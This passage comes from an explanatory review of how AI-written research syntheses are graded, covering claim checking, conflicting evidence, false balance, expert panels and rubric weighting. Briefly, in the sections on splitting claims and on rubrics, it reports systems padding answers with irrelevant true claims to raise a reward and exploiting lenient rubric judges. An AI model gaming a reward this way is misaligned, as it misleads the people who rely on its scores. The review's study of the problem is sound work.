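However, a claim can be false even if its cited source supports it. In the 20-trial example, Answer A can cite each of its eight trials correctly and score 1.0 on both measures, while Answer B scores 0.95. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its checker to give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. It must also treat a source that supports only part of a claim as partial support, and must not count a source it couldn't obtain as a contradiction.

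### When the sources conflict or are wrong

A report can support the claim "Magnesium reduces mortality after a heart attack" by citing one of the small favourable trials, and the claim will pass a citation check. A checker that searches the web may accept the claim if it finds the small trials, or reject it if it finds the very large trial that showed no effect, so its verdict depends on the order of the search results.

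If the checker finds both supporting and contradicting sources, the label usually hides the conflict. VeriScore calls such a claim inconclusive and then counts it as unsupported. This seemed harmless when Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from general answers, because only seven had conflicting evidence, but it matters much more in contested research. *ElementCheck* puts unresolved conflicts under "not enough information", which its main test combines with refuted claims. A disputed claim, a false claim and a claim about which the search found nothing therefore all get the same mark.

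Retrieving counter-evidence helps most with this failure. A checker can search for studies on both sides and label the claim as disputed, which is how scores built to detect conflicting sources work. It can then accept "small trials found a benefit, but the largest trial did not" and reject the flat statement that magnesium works. The checker still has to recognise a real conflict, though. Two trials can both be right if they treated different patients, and according to the instructions in *CompareDR*, results obtained under different conditions do not necessarily contradict each other.

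Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen, so agreement with it is a poor test of truth. In one of the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, an AI system wrote that the film *Kick* had won its director several debut awards. The same claim appeared in Wikipedia's text, so someone who checked only that sentence would have accepted it. But a table on Wikipedia listed only one award, and the news article cited for the claim did not support it.

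Wider searching can catch an inherited error if somebody has published a correction, a retraction or a conflicting result, but not if every available source repeats the error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checker reviews existing papers and cannot run a new experiment when published findings are missing or conflict.

### What gets lost when a text is in pieces

Splitting a report into claims can cause other errors, even when the checker has all the evidence. It can remove a hedge. "The drug may shorten hospital stays in older patients, although the trials were small" can become "The drug shortens hospital stays" and "The trials were small." The checker may then reject a claim that the report never made. Splitting can also hide a real error. "The drug works because it reduces inflammation" can become "The drug works" and "The drug reduces inflammation", and both may be true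 even if the drug works for another reason. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that claims altered in this way can be factual and still misrepresent the original text.

The check of 410 split claims found very few distortions, but encyclopedia-style answers contain few of the qualifications common in a good review. If splitting a sentence drops a hedge, more searching won't restore it, because the checker is looking up the altered claim. Keeping the whole sentence is therefore safer for a synthesis. *ElementCheck* keeps it in view throughout, and Huang and colleagues label whole sentences, marking a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is. That rule is strict, since one wrong date can fail a sentence with four correct findings. A checker can also be too lenient with long claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the model often accepted a whole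 multi-part claim on evidence for only some of its parts.

The score also misses emphasis, because it gives every claim the same weight. An answer could describe the eight favourable trials over three pages and mention the other 12, accurately, in its last sentence. Every claim would be true and every trial included, so neither the score nor a search for counter-evidence would reveal the imbalance.

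Equal weights also make the score depend on how finely the program splits the text. A text with one true statement and one false one has a precision of 0.5. If the program splits the true statement into four claims, precision rises to 0.8. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a remark about a Napoleonic museum called Longwood House into four overlapping claims, one of which was that Longwood House is a place.

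A system trained on such a score can learn to exploit this. Amatya and colleagues studied one training method that rewarded supported claims with little regard for relevance. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every system that wrote long answers. The true effect may be smaller, because the model that filtered the claims also removed many relevant ones.

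The most serious loss from checking a synthesis claim by claim is the inference from the studies to a conclusion. Suppose an answer reports all 20 trials correctly and then concludes that the drug does not work. That conclusion may be wrong, because the 12 unfavourable trials may have been too small to detect a benefit, as in the trials of chest compressions. If it is wrong, the answer still scores 0.95, because the conclusion is only one of 21 claims. Answer B got the same precision for misreporting a single trial.

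The checker may also be unable to judge the conclusion. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that the impeachment of the US president Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting that sentence loses its point, and verifying it takes an argument about later events. Huang and colleagues note that conclusions drawn from many papers often carry no citation, so a check of citations can miss them. *CompareDR* lets its checker combine several sources but not supply missing premises. This prevents the checker from inventing support, but in a disputed field the missing premise is often what researchers disagree about, such as whether to trust the largest trial over the pooled result.

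A checker could instead search for a published review that reaches the same conclusion. For a disputed question, though, it may find one review that supports the conclusion and another that rejects it.

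## Judging whether an answer represents a dispute fairly

When published reviews contradict each other, a grader can check whether an answer describes the disagreement fairly without deciding which conclusion is right. A fair account names the main positions, weights them by their evidence and explains what would decide between them. For magnesium after a heart attack, it would report that the small trials and the very large one had conflicting results, and give the possible reasons. It might then suggest a search for unpublished trials, or a large trial with the same kind of patients and treatment as the small trials that found a benefit.

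A program can check whether an answer names every position on a given list. Checking whether the answer weights each position appropriately is harder, because the grader needs some measure of how strong the evidence for each one is.

### Counting papers and weighing them

The easiest measure is the number of papers on each side, which reviewers call vote counting. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call it unacceptable when the votes depend on statistical significance.

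Suppose a drug works, but each of 20 trials is so small that it has only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit. About eight trials will show a significant benefit and 12 will not, so the drug loses if each trial counts as a vote. But if the drug did nothing, only about one trial in 40 would show a significant benefit by luck. Eight significant results in 20 trials are therefore strong evidence that the drug works, unless many unfavourable trials went unpublished.

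Counting papers also assumes they are independent. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* found that, in research on whether chlorinated pools cause childhood asthma, five of the six most-cited authors worked in the same research group. Ten papers from one group may share a method and its faults, so they can be weaker evidence than three papers from separate groups.

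Counts are more useful for settled questions. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, collected 718 claims from expert-maintained databases. One group of claims concerns which proteins regulate which genes. A claim in this group counts as supported if at least five papers agree on the direction of the effect, and as refuted if every sentence the experts collected denies it. Claims on which the papers split get neither label, so the test leaves out active disputes.

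Reading a few papers was not enough to judge even settled claims reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 of the claims using one expert-chosen abstract for each, and matched the label 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from a search, it matched 52.2% of the time, partly because it tended to treat missing support as refutation. A system that searched repeatedly and recorded each paper's stance matched about 80% of the time. A grader that looks up one or two papers to check whether "most researchers agree" will therefore often be wrong.

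### False balance and false consensus

An answer can misrepresent a dispute through false balance, which is presenting positions as equals although the evidence strongly favours one, or through false consensus, which is reporting agreement that does not exist. Climate change is the standard example of false balance. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* compared 224 climate scientists with 224 contrarians and found that the scientists had 17 times the citation authority. An article that gave each group half its space would badly misrepresent the field.

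One-sidedness and false balance are opposite errors, so correcting one can cause the other. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tests an instruction for systems whose sources may lean to one side. The instruction tells the model not to accept a conclusion just because a document is longer or more forceful, and to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This is good advice if "equally" means with the same scrutiny, but a model that takes it to mean that both sides deserve the same weight will produce false balance whenever one side has better evidence.

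Some metrics treat every source as deserving equal weight. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) scores how evenly a summary draws on its sources. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each source contributed to the probability of the summary. It then measures how unequal those contributions are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. This is reasonable in the paper's own test, where all the sources are equally valid. But if applied to the magnesium trials, the metric would give the best score to a summary that relied as much on the first trial, with 111 patients, as on the one with roughly 50,000.

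Graders may also fail to notice either error. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models retreat into false balance when a user sounds sceptical of science. None did, but Llama used about three times as much language asserting a consensus, while Mistral hardly changed. Llama's response is harmless if the science is settled, but on a disputed question it would suggest a false consensus. A judge that scored the answers from 0 to 3 recorded almost no change, and the shift appeared only in continuous measures of the wording.

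### A panel of cuprate specialists

Experts can judge balance directly, although it takes a lot of work. Guo and colleagues assembled a panel of experts who wrote 67 questions about cuprates and defined the literature that the answers should draw on. The researchers took 15 review articles that the experts recommended, collected the papers those articles cite and added 28 recent experimental papers, which gave 3,279 papers in total. A language model sorted these into theory and experiment by title and abstract, and the study used the 1,726 experimental papers.

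Six AI systems answered the questions. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini could search the web. The other two worked from the 1,726 papers. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user uploads. The other was a system the researchers built, which could also retrieve figures.

Nine experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities:

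- balance, meaning that the answer presents several perspectives where the field disagrees
- comprehensiveness, meaning that it leaves out no known experimental facts
- succinctness
- support from trustworthy experiments, with citations

Each expert graded only some of the questions. The researchers kept a score only if the same expert had graded every system's answer to that question for the same quality, so a strict expert could not put one system at a disadvantage.

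NotebookLM scored highest on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence, and its lead on balance over each of the other systems was far too large to be chance. The custom system did less well, significantly outscoring all four web systems only on evidence. For balance, it scored significantly higher than Perplexity and Claude but not ChatGPT or Gemini, and Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, place Gemini among the top three. The two accounts of the study conflict on succinctness. Guo and colleagues describe NotebookLM as marginally better than the web systems, while Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of all.

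The evidence that a curated corpus improves balance therefore comes mostly from NotebookLM. The researchers instructed NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, but they describe no such instruction for the web systems, so the study can't separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the prompt.

The experts also thought NotebookLM sometimes overemphasized competing viewpoints. One question was about pairing symmetry, which is how the pairing of electrons varies with direction. NotebookLM correctly answered that most experiments support a form called d-wave, but it also presented early evidence for another form, s-wave, in some cuprates, without mentioning that later papers in the same corpus had revised this view. A grader that counts viewpoints would give the answer credit for including the outdated one.

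An answer can also present several viewpoints and still miss the main disagreement. NotebookLM's answer about the evidence for a quantum critical point described three perspectives, all of which accepted that such a point exists in some form. It left out the opposing view that ordinary band structure might explain the specific-heat peak. This omission is forgivable because the question asked for supporting evidence.

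The experts also saw false consensus, with the systems presenting speculative claims as accepted science in a tone authoritative enough to mislead a newcomer. Venugopalan and Kim report that this was a particular problem for systems that relied on the open web.

The systems answered in December 2024, and today's models are far stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because specialists can recognise outdated or missing positions, and blinding prevents them from favouring a particular product. However, few people can do this grading, and the panel would have to repeat it for every new model. The study also doesn't report how often two experts gave an answer the same score for balance, which matters because the experts themselves disagree about the field.

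### Two experts on the Spanish plume

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) shows how far two experts can differ. It starts from a published review of 102 articles that use the term "Spanish plume" for a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. The term originally meant a layer of warm, dry air that lies over moister air and holds back storms until they break out violently. Only 18 of the articles discuss the plume in any depth, and the rest mention it in passing.

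The researchers gave all 102 articles to three tools: NotebookLM, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including the areas of agreement and disagreement. The prompt contained sensible rules for describing a dispute. The tools had to give more weight to articles that analyse the plume than to passing mentions, and they could not present repeated but unsupported claims as facts. They could call something a consensus only if the sources demonstrated it. For every theme, they had to list the sources that contradicted or qualified each claim, and state how strong the evidence was and what remained uncertain.

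Two experts rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written which synthesis. Reviewer A was the lead author of the published review. Reviewer B studies severe storms but had no part in it. The table gives their average ratings.

| Reviewer | Tool | Writing | Depth | Accuracy | Insight | Usefulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.68 |
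| A | Codex | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| A | Claude Code | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.32 |
| B | NotebookLM | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.78 |
| B | Codex | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| B | Claude Code | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.82 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. This may be partly because the prompt penalised unsupported statements but never rewarded justified interpretation. A tool can follow such a prompt safely by only reporting what each article found, but the reader then has to work out which side has the better case.

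Reviewer A ranked Claude Code first and Codex last, while reviewer B ranked Codex first, though B's averages are so close together that their order may be chance. The reviewers gave the same rating 24% of the time and were within one point of each other 67% of the time, compared with 20% and 52% if both had picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random. Some of the gap arises because reviewer A's ratings were 0.94 points higher on average. But a program trained to imitate reviewer A would still rank a different tool first than one trained to imitate reviewer B.

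Reviewers A and B agreed more about false consensus. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus" when covering the theme of agreement in the literature, despite the rule in the prompt. Reviewer B challenged the phrase, and reviewer A noticed that the wording from all three tools was unusually confident on this theme. The request may have contributed to this, since a tool that has to list areas of agreement will probably find some. A grader could search for words such as "consensus" and check each use against the sources, but would also need to catch the same claim in other words.

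One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, which contradicts the original definition. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a claim checker could have found a source for it and marked it as supported. To catch the error, a grader has to know the history of the term or at least notice that the articles use it in incompatible ways. Claude Code listed among the gaps in the research that some articles call the dry air the plume, while others use the name for the moist air beneath. That is close to a fair account of a dispute about terminology, because it identifies both uses and lets the reader tell them apart.

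In a separate task, the tools had trouble deciding which articles deserved weight. They identified all 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth, but also put 40% to 79% of the articles that mention it only in passing in that group. A tool that makes this mistake will overestimate how many researchers have examined a claim.

The study covers one topic and one run of each tool, and Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that reviewer A may have been too close to the subject. They therefore rely on what both reviewers found rather than on either reviewer's ranking.

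### Scoring conflict automatically

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to automate part of the judgment. It checks for sources that contradict a claim as well as sources that support it.

A language model first splits the answer into claims. It then compares each claim with each source and labels the source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A source counts as supporting even if it backs only part of the claim, so that a sentence describing both sides can win support from both. The program then computes two scores:

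CS-C = claims with both supporting and contradicting sources / all claims

CS-R = average over claims of contradicting sources / (supporting + contradicting sources)

Suppose the sources are three small trials in which magnesium reduced deaths and one very large trial in which it did not.

| Answer | Sources for and against each claim | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Magnesium reduces mortality" | 3 for, 1 against | 1 | 0.25 |
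| "Magnesium does not reduce mortality" | 1 for, 3 against | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Small trials found a benefit, but the largest did not", kept whole | 4 for, 0 against | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into the two flat claims above | 3 for, 1 against; 1 for, 3 against | 1 | 0.50 |

The third answer gets a perfect score for describing the conflict, as intended. But if the program splits its sentence carelessly, the same answer gets a worse CS-R than the one-sided claim that magnesium works. Another problem is that CS-R counts sources, so in the first two rows the claim that agrees with three small trials scores better than the claim that agrees with the one very large trial.

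ConflictScore also doesn't penalize false balance. If 99 good studies support a claim and one poor study contradicts it, an answer that flatly states the claim gets a CS-C of 1. An answer that calls the evidence "mixed" can get a better score, 0, because every study supports part of that description. An answer that avoids the disputed question also does well.

Liu and colleagues tested the step that detects conflicts on 2,293 items assembled from existing datasets, each with a claim and several documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the program correctly judged whether the documents conflicted 93.5% of the time. It recognised 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. Two other models did about as well.

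Most of these items are easier than a research dispute. More than half come from datasets built by altering documents to contain a false answer, such as a wrong founding date for a university. Only 434 involve controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Two language models labelled the documents for those questions, and the dataset kept only the documents on which the models agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The program was 92% accurate on these items overall, but only 84% accurate on the 79 without a conflict.

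The researchers also examined 50 errors. In 28, the dataset's own label was wrong. In another 11, the program erred because a document contained statements on both sides. This could be a bigger problem with scientific sources, since a good review article usually presents evidence on both sides.

The validation covers only detecting a conflict between sources, not judging whether an answer handles it fairly. Liu and colleagues did score whole reports, but they did not compare the scores with experts' ratings of balance. They had three models write 100 short reports each from conflicting sources, once with an ordinary prompt, once with brief instructions to acknowledge disagreement, and once with detailed ones. The instructions barely helped. For GPT-5.4-Mini, CS-C fell from 0.513 to 0.504 with the brief instructions and to 0.502 with the detailed ones. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed instructions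 raised it from 0.539 to 0.558.

The models may have ignored the instructions, or they may have followed them by writing "one source reports a benefit" and "another reports none", which the program then counted as two one-sided claims. Liu and colleagues suggest the second explanation. Experts would have to read the reports to find out which is right.

In another experiment, models revised their answers to a truthfulness test after seeing which claims had conflicting sources. Accuracy rose for all four models tested, for example from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Part of that gain came from the instruction to pay attention to the evidence, since a prompt with that instruction but no conflict scores reached 86.8%. Counting documents can also make an answer worse. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling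 it are illegal, but changed its answer because several documents claimed that chewing it is illegal too. ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, and Liu and colleagues propose weighting them by reliability.

### Extracting a consensus from thousands of papers

Someone has to supply those weights, and one possible source is the literature itself. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this for superconductivity. Physicists have proposed several mechanisms for binding electrons into the pairs that carry current without resistance, and still disagree about which operates in which materials.

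The researchers found 179,538 papers published between 1950 and 2025 and kept the most-cited 10% from each year, almost 18,000 papers. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine mechanisms. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5, guided by about 25 examples that experts prepared. It also recorded the material and the kinds of evidence. Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism.

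To estimate the consensus, they adjusted each score for the paper's influence and methods:

adjusted score = Z × O × C × (1/N) Σ e^(−α(2026 − tⱼ))

Here O is the original score, C is the number of citations, N is the number of techniques the paper uses, tⱼ is the year technique j was introduced, and Z is a scaling constant. With α at 0.05, a technique from 2006 has a weight of 0.37 and one from 1986 has a weight of 0.14. Of two papers that support a mechanism equally, one with 1,000 citations and a 1986 technique counts slightly more (135) than one with 300 citations and a 2006 technique (110). In cuprates, the adjustment increased the support for charge density waves (regular ripples in electron density).

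Cheng and colleagues tested the scoring on 50 randomly chosen papers. They reworded the prompts and the abstracts, changed how much randomness the model used, and substituted other OpenAI models. The ranking of the mechanisms and the overall spread of scores stayed much the same, though changing the model made the largest difference.

This shows that the result does not depend on the prompt's particular wording, but the model could still be misreading the papers. If it treats "consistent with magnetic fluctuations" as full support for that mechanism, it will probably do so however the prompt is worded, and related models may make the same mistake. The test also compared overall distributions, which can stay the same while the scores of individual papers change. If the 50 papers resemble the full set, only about 15 of them support any mechanism, so much of the stability may come from papers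 that score zero every time.

The researchers also point out that many of the patterns match what physicists already know. For instance, papers that favour magnetic fluctuations often rely on neutron scattering, a standard technique for studying magnetism. This is better evidence than stability, but it concerns facts that nobody disputes. A model could get them all right and still misjudge how strongly the papers support each side of a dispute. Comparing the model's scores with experts' scores for the same papers would test this directly, but the main article reports no such comparison.

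The citation weights raise a separate difficulty because researchers cite papers for many reasons. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* notes that a citation can be anything from an attribution to an outright dismissal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish supportive citations from critical ones. A famous paper that most later authors reject could therefore add a lot of weight to the position it defends.

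A weak claim can gather many supportive citations. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes this in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The review traced the citations in 51 follow-up studies and found that authors who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced well-known statistics on food and water through thousands of documents, looking for citation chains that end in a source that either gives no reference for the claim or never makes it.

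The superconductivity study uses citations twice, first to choose the papers and then to weight them. A good argument that few people cite can be excluded at the first step, and no later adjustment can restore it. Weighting techniques by how recent they are is also questionable. A technique from 1926 would get a weight of less than 1%, yet specific heat measurement is even older and remains central to the argument over quantum critical points.

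Cheng and colleagues do not claim to have settled the debate, and they accept that citations do not necessarily reflect scientific truth. Their map is more useful for finding positions than for deciding how much weight each deserves. A grader could use it to check whether an answer about cuprates omits a mechanism that hundreds of influential papers support. The map could also help a grader check a statement about what most researchers believe, because citations give some indication of opinion in a field.

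Weights based on evidence require someone to examine how each study was done. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* suggests that language models can do some of this work. The researchers tested models on papers about one suspected link between a microbe and a cancer, chosen partly because the evidence conflicts. The result is encouraging, but one link cannot show that the method works for other microbes or in other fields. Trained reviewers also often disagree about the quality of the same trial, so someone would still have to decide which experts a model should match.

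## Rubrics: who writes the criteria and how they are weighted

A judge that decides afresh how much each position in a dispute matters may decide differently for every answer. A rubric fixes those decisions in advance through its criteria and their weights. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

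where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric on magnesium after a heart attack might have four criteria:

- reports that small trials found fewer deaths with magnesium (weight 3)
- reports that the very large trial found no effect (weight 3)
- explains why the results might differ (weight 3)
- gives the number of patients in the very large trial (weight 1)

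An answer that does everything except explain the difference scores 7/10, or 0.7. Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading program by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), subtracts these penalties from the points earned but leaves the points available unchanged. If the penalty for claiming that all experts agree is two points, an answer that also makes this mistake drops to 5/10, or 0.5.

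Judging an answer against one criterion is easier than grading the whole answer, and anyone who doubts the score can see which criteria the answer failed. But choosing the criteria and their weights is still a judgment about what matters, and another rubric writer could reasonably choose differently.

### Where the criteria come from

The most direct way to get criteria is to ask experts. For *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) had experts write or check rubrics for 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. The rubric for legal summaries has about 26 items, including the remedy sought, and took more than ten hours to create. The same rubric is used for every case in the task, so this work isn't repeated for each one. For each item, a judge model compares the information in the answer with that in a human-written reference, and every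 item counts equally.

*Xpertbench* (2026) has a separate rubric for each of its 1,346 tasks. To save time, a language model drafts each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then develops the draft into a list of criteria, usually 15 to 40, and weights each from 1 to 10. A second expert in the same field reviews the criteria and weights and sends back any that need work.

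Both benchmarks avoid many disputes through their choice of tasks. Ruan and colleagues picked tasks for which a rubric could be consistent and objective, and *Xpertbench* dropped tasks that relied on subjective preference. *PRBench* (2025), a test in finance and law, asks for criteria that most readers would mark the same way, and reports 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the criteria are valid. These rules make the marks more reliable, but readers can agree that an answer says magnesium works and still disagree about whether it should say so.

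Language models can also draft criteria from several points of view. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a method in which a language model plays five experts, each of whom independently proposes what an answer should achieve. The method then merges their proposals into one weighted list. This costs little and may catch criteria that one author would forget. However, experts played by one model may share its blind spots, and the merged list has only one set of weights even if the experts disagreed.

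Another approach is to draft many criteria and keep those that judges apply consistently. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected reports on each from ten AI systems. Language models drafted 14,450 yes-or-no criteria from these reports. Three judge models then applied each criterion to all ten reports, and the researchers kept the 3,687 criteria on which all three agreed for every report. They also dropped 1,087 of these that did not distinguish between the systems, nearly all because every report met them, leaving 2,600.

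The first filter is so strict that its rejection rate is a poor measure of how many criteria were disputed. In a sample of 4,052 single marks, the three judge models were unanimous on 85%. If their disagreements fell at random, only about 19% of criteria would survive all ten reports, and 26% did. But the filter tends to remove criteria that people dispute. Three financial analysts marked the same sample and disagreed among themselves on 17% of the items where the models were unanimous, compared with 60% of the items where the models disagreed. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not independently proven correct.

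Finally, a model can learn to write criteria from experts' choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair answering the same question. For each pair, three experts from a pool of 16 chose the better report, and the majority choice became the label. The researchers then trained a model to write a rubric for each question. A judge scored both reports with the rubric, and the model got a reward of +1 if the preferred report scored higher and −1 if it did not. Training also used two other signals, one for the rubric's format and one for a judge model's rating of its quality.

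On pairs of reports not used in training, a general rubric written by people picked the preferred report 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question reached 60.8%, and the best trained model reached 65.7%. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because a majority vote is easier to predict than one expert's choice.

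In 42% of the pairs, one of the three experts disagreed with the other two, and the label does not record this. A rubric learned from such labels will tend to favour the majority's taste. The labels also don't include reasons, so the model has to infer whether the experts preferred a report for its evidence or its prose.

### How weights can decide the winner

Suppose a rubric scores each answer on coverage (how much of the relevant research it reports) and critique (how well it examines that research). Answer X lists all the important trials but says little about their weaknesses, so it scores 1.0 on coverage and 0.2 on critique. Answer Y leaves out some trials but examines the rest carefully, so it scores 0.6 on coverage and 0.8 on critique.

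| Weight of coverage | Weight of critique | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Two experts can agree on every mark and still disagree about which synthesis is better. One who gives coverage a weight of 0.7 prefers synthesis X, and one who gives it 0.3 prefers synthesis Y. A more accurate judge would not settle this, because the experts disagree only about the weights. Averaging their weights makes Y the winner but provides no reason to reject the first expert's weighting. Both weightings may be reasonable. Someone planning a new trial needs to know about all the earlier ones, while a doctor choosing a treatment may care more about which trials to trust.

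Even when every criterion has the same weight, a quality counts for more if more criteria cover it. If seven of ten criteria concern coverage, coverage has a weight of 0.7 whether or not anyone intended it. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, a less informative answer wins because three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation. Overlap could also skew the grading of a disputed question. A rubric with one criterion for each of five small magnesium trials and one for the very large trial gives the small trials together five times the weight of the large one.

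A benchmark can make the choice visible by reporting coverage and critique separately, or by stating the weights at which the ranking changes. Here, X wins only if coverage has a weight above 0.6. Readers can then decide which answer suits their purpose.

### Agreement on the marks

Judges don't always agree on the marks. Rao and Callison-Burch used *Autorubric* on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 expert-designed criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. Two judge models marked answers from three deep-research systems.

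| System | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the top system's lead was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge (p = 0.003, compared with p = 0.219 with Gemini as the judge). OpenAI's score differed by 0.15 between the two judges, more than the gap between the top two systems under either judge. ResearcherBench originally used an older Claude model as the judge and reported OpenAI slightly ahead of Gemini, at 0.703 to 0.693.

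The judges gave the same mark 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of marks for criteria that call for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% for criteria about listing things or going into depth. This fits the idea that critique is harder to mark than coverage. The evidence is thin, though, because the two lower figures rest on 27 and 84 marks, and disagreement on the other types of criteria ranged from about 20% to 37%.

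Some of the disagreement may be ordinary error unrelated to disputed research. In a separate test on students' answers to college chemistry questions, a judge model gave the same mark as the human graders only 78.0% of the time. Showing it five graded examples raised this to 80.7%.

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), tested which expert opinions a rubric can reproduce. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and stated what each would have to achieve to succeed. A language model turned these conditions into rubrics, which the scientists edited. Nine AI agents then carried out the studies and wrote them up. None of the 135 submissions met every condition.

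To check the grading, the researchers asked the scientists to read three of the AI-written papers on their own topic without knowing which agent had written them. They split the scientists' comments into individual points, then counted how many the rubric covered and how often the judge model's verdict on those points matched the scientists'.

| What the scientists assessed | Points raised | Addressed by the rubric | Same verdict from the judge |
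|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the study's goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

Using the rubric, the judge agreed with the scientists on every point about the goal but on only 48% of the points about quality and impact. The perfect agreement on the goal is slightly less impressive than it looks, because every submission fell short somewhere, so a very harsh judge would also have agreed often. Still, the rubrics were written before the papers, so the scientists had stated in advance most of what they later found lacking.

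The points that the rubric missed or the judge got wrong mostly required subjective evaluation. For example, a scientist reviewing a paper on a new way to model the forces between atoms complained that its statements about prior work were "summaries of that work and not how it motivated the present work". The rubric had two items on this point, and the judge passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The reviewer agreed that the comparisons were there, but objected that they did not explain why the new method took the form it did. A literature synthesis has a similar fault if its conclusion does not follow from the studies it describes.

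### What a rubric can do with a dispute

When research is disputed, a rubric writer can require a particular verdict, require the answer to name both sides, or leave the dispute out.

A criterion that requires a particular verdict is easy to mark, and a vague answer cannot meet it. But it also fails people who have read the evidence correctly. The magnesium readers ended up split five to three on whether a benefit had been shown, so requiring either verdict would fail some of them. Such a criterion also rewards a system for guessing which side the rubric's author is on.

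Requiring an answer to present both sides lets either group pass, but someone has to decide which positions count as sides, and including a fringe position encourages false balance. An answer can also meet the criterion in one sentence without weighing anything. Ruan and colleagues saw a similar gap between mentioning a required item and getting it right. The 2025 models they tested wrote something relevant for over 67% of the required items, but the best one scored 26.8% when the content also had to match the reference.

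Judges also tend to err on criteria with several parts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 53,447 cases in which a judge passed a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of them, the answer had met only some parts of the criterion. For example, a judge might pass an answer on the criterion "reports the small trials and the large one" when the answer reports only the small trials. Splitting the criterion in two prevents this error, but then a one-sided answer gets half the credit.

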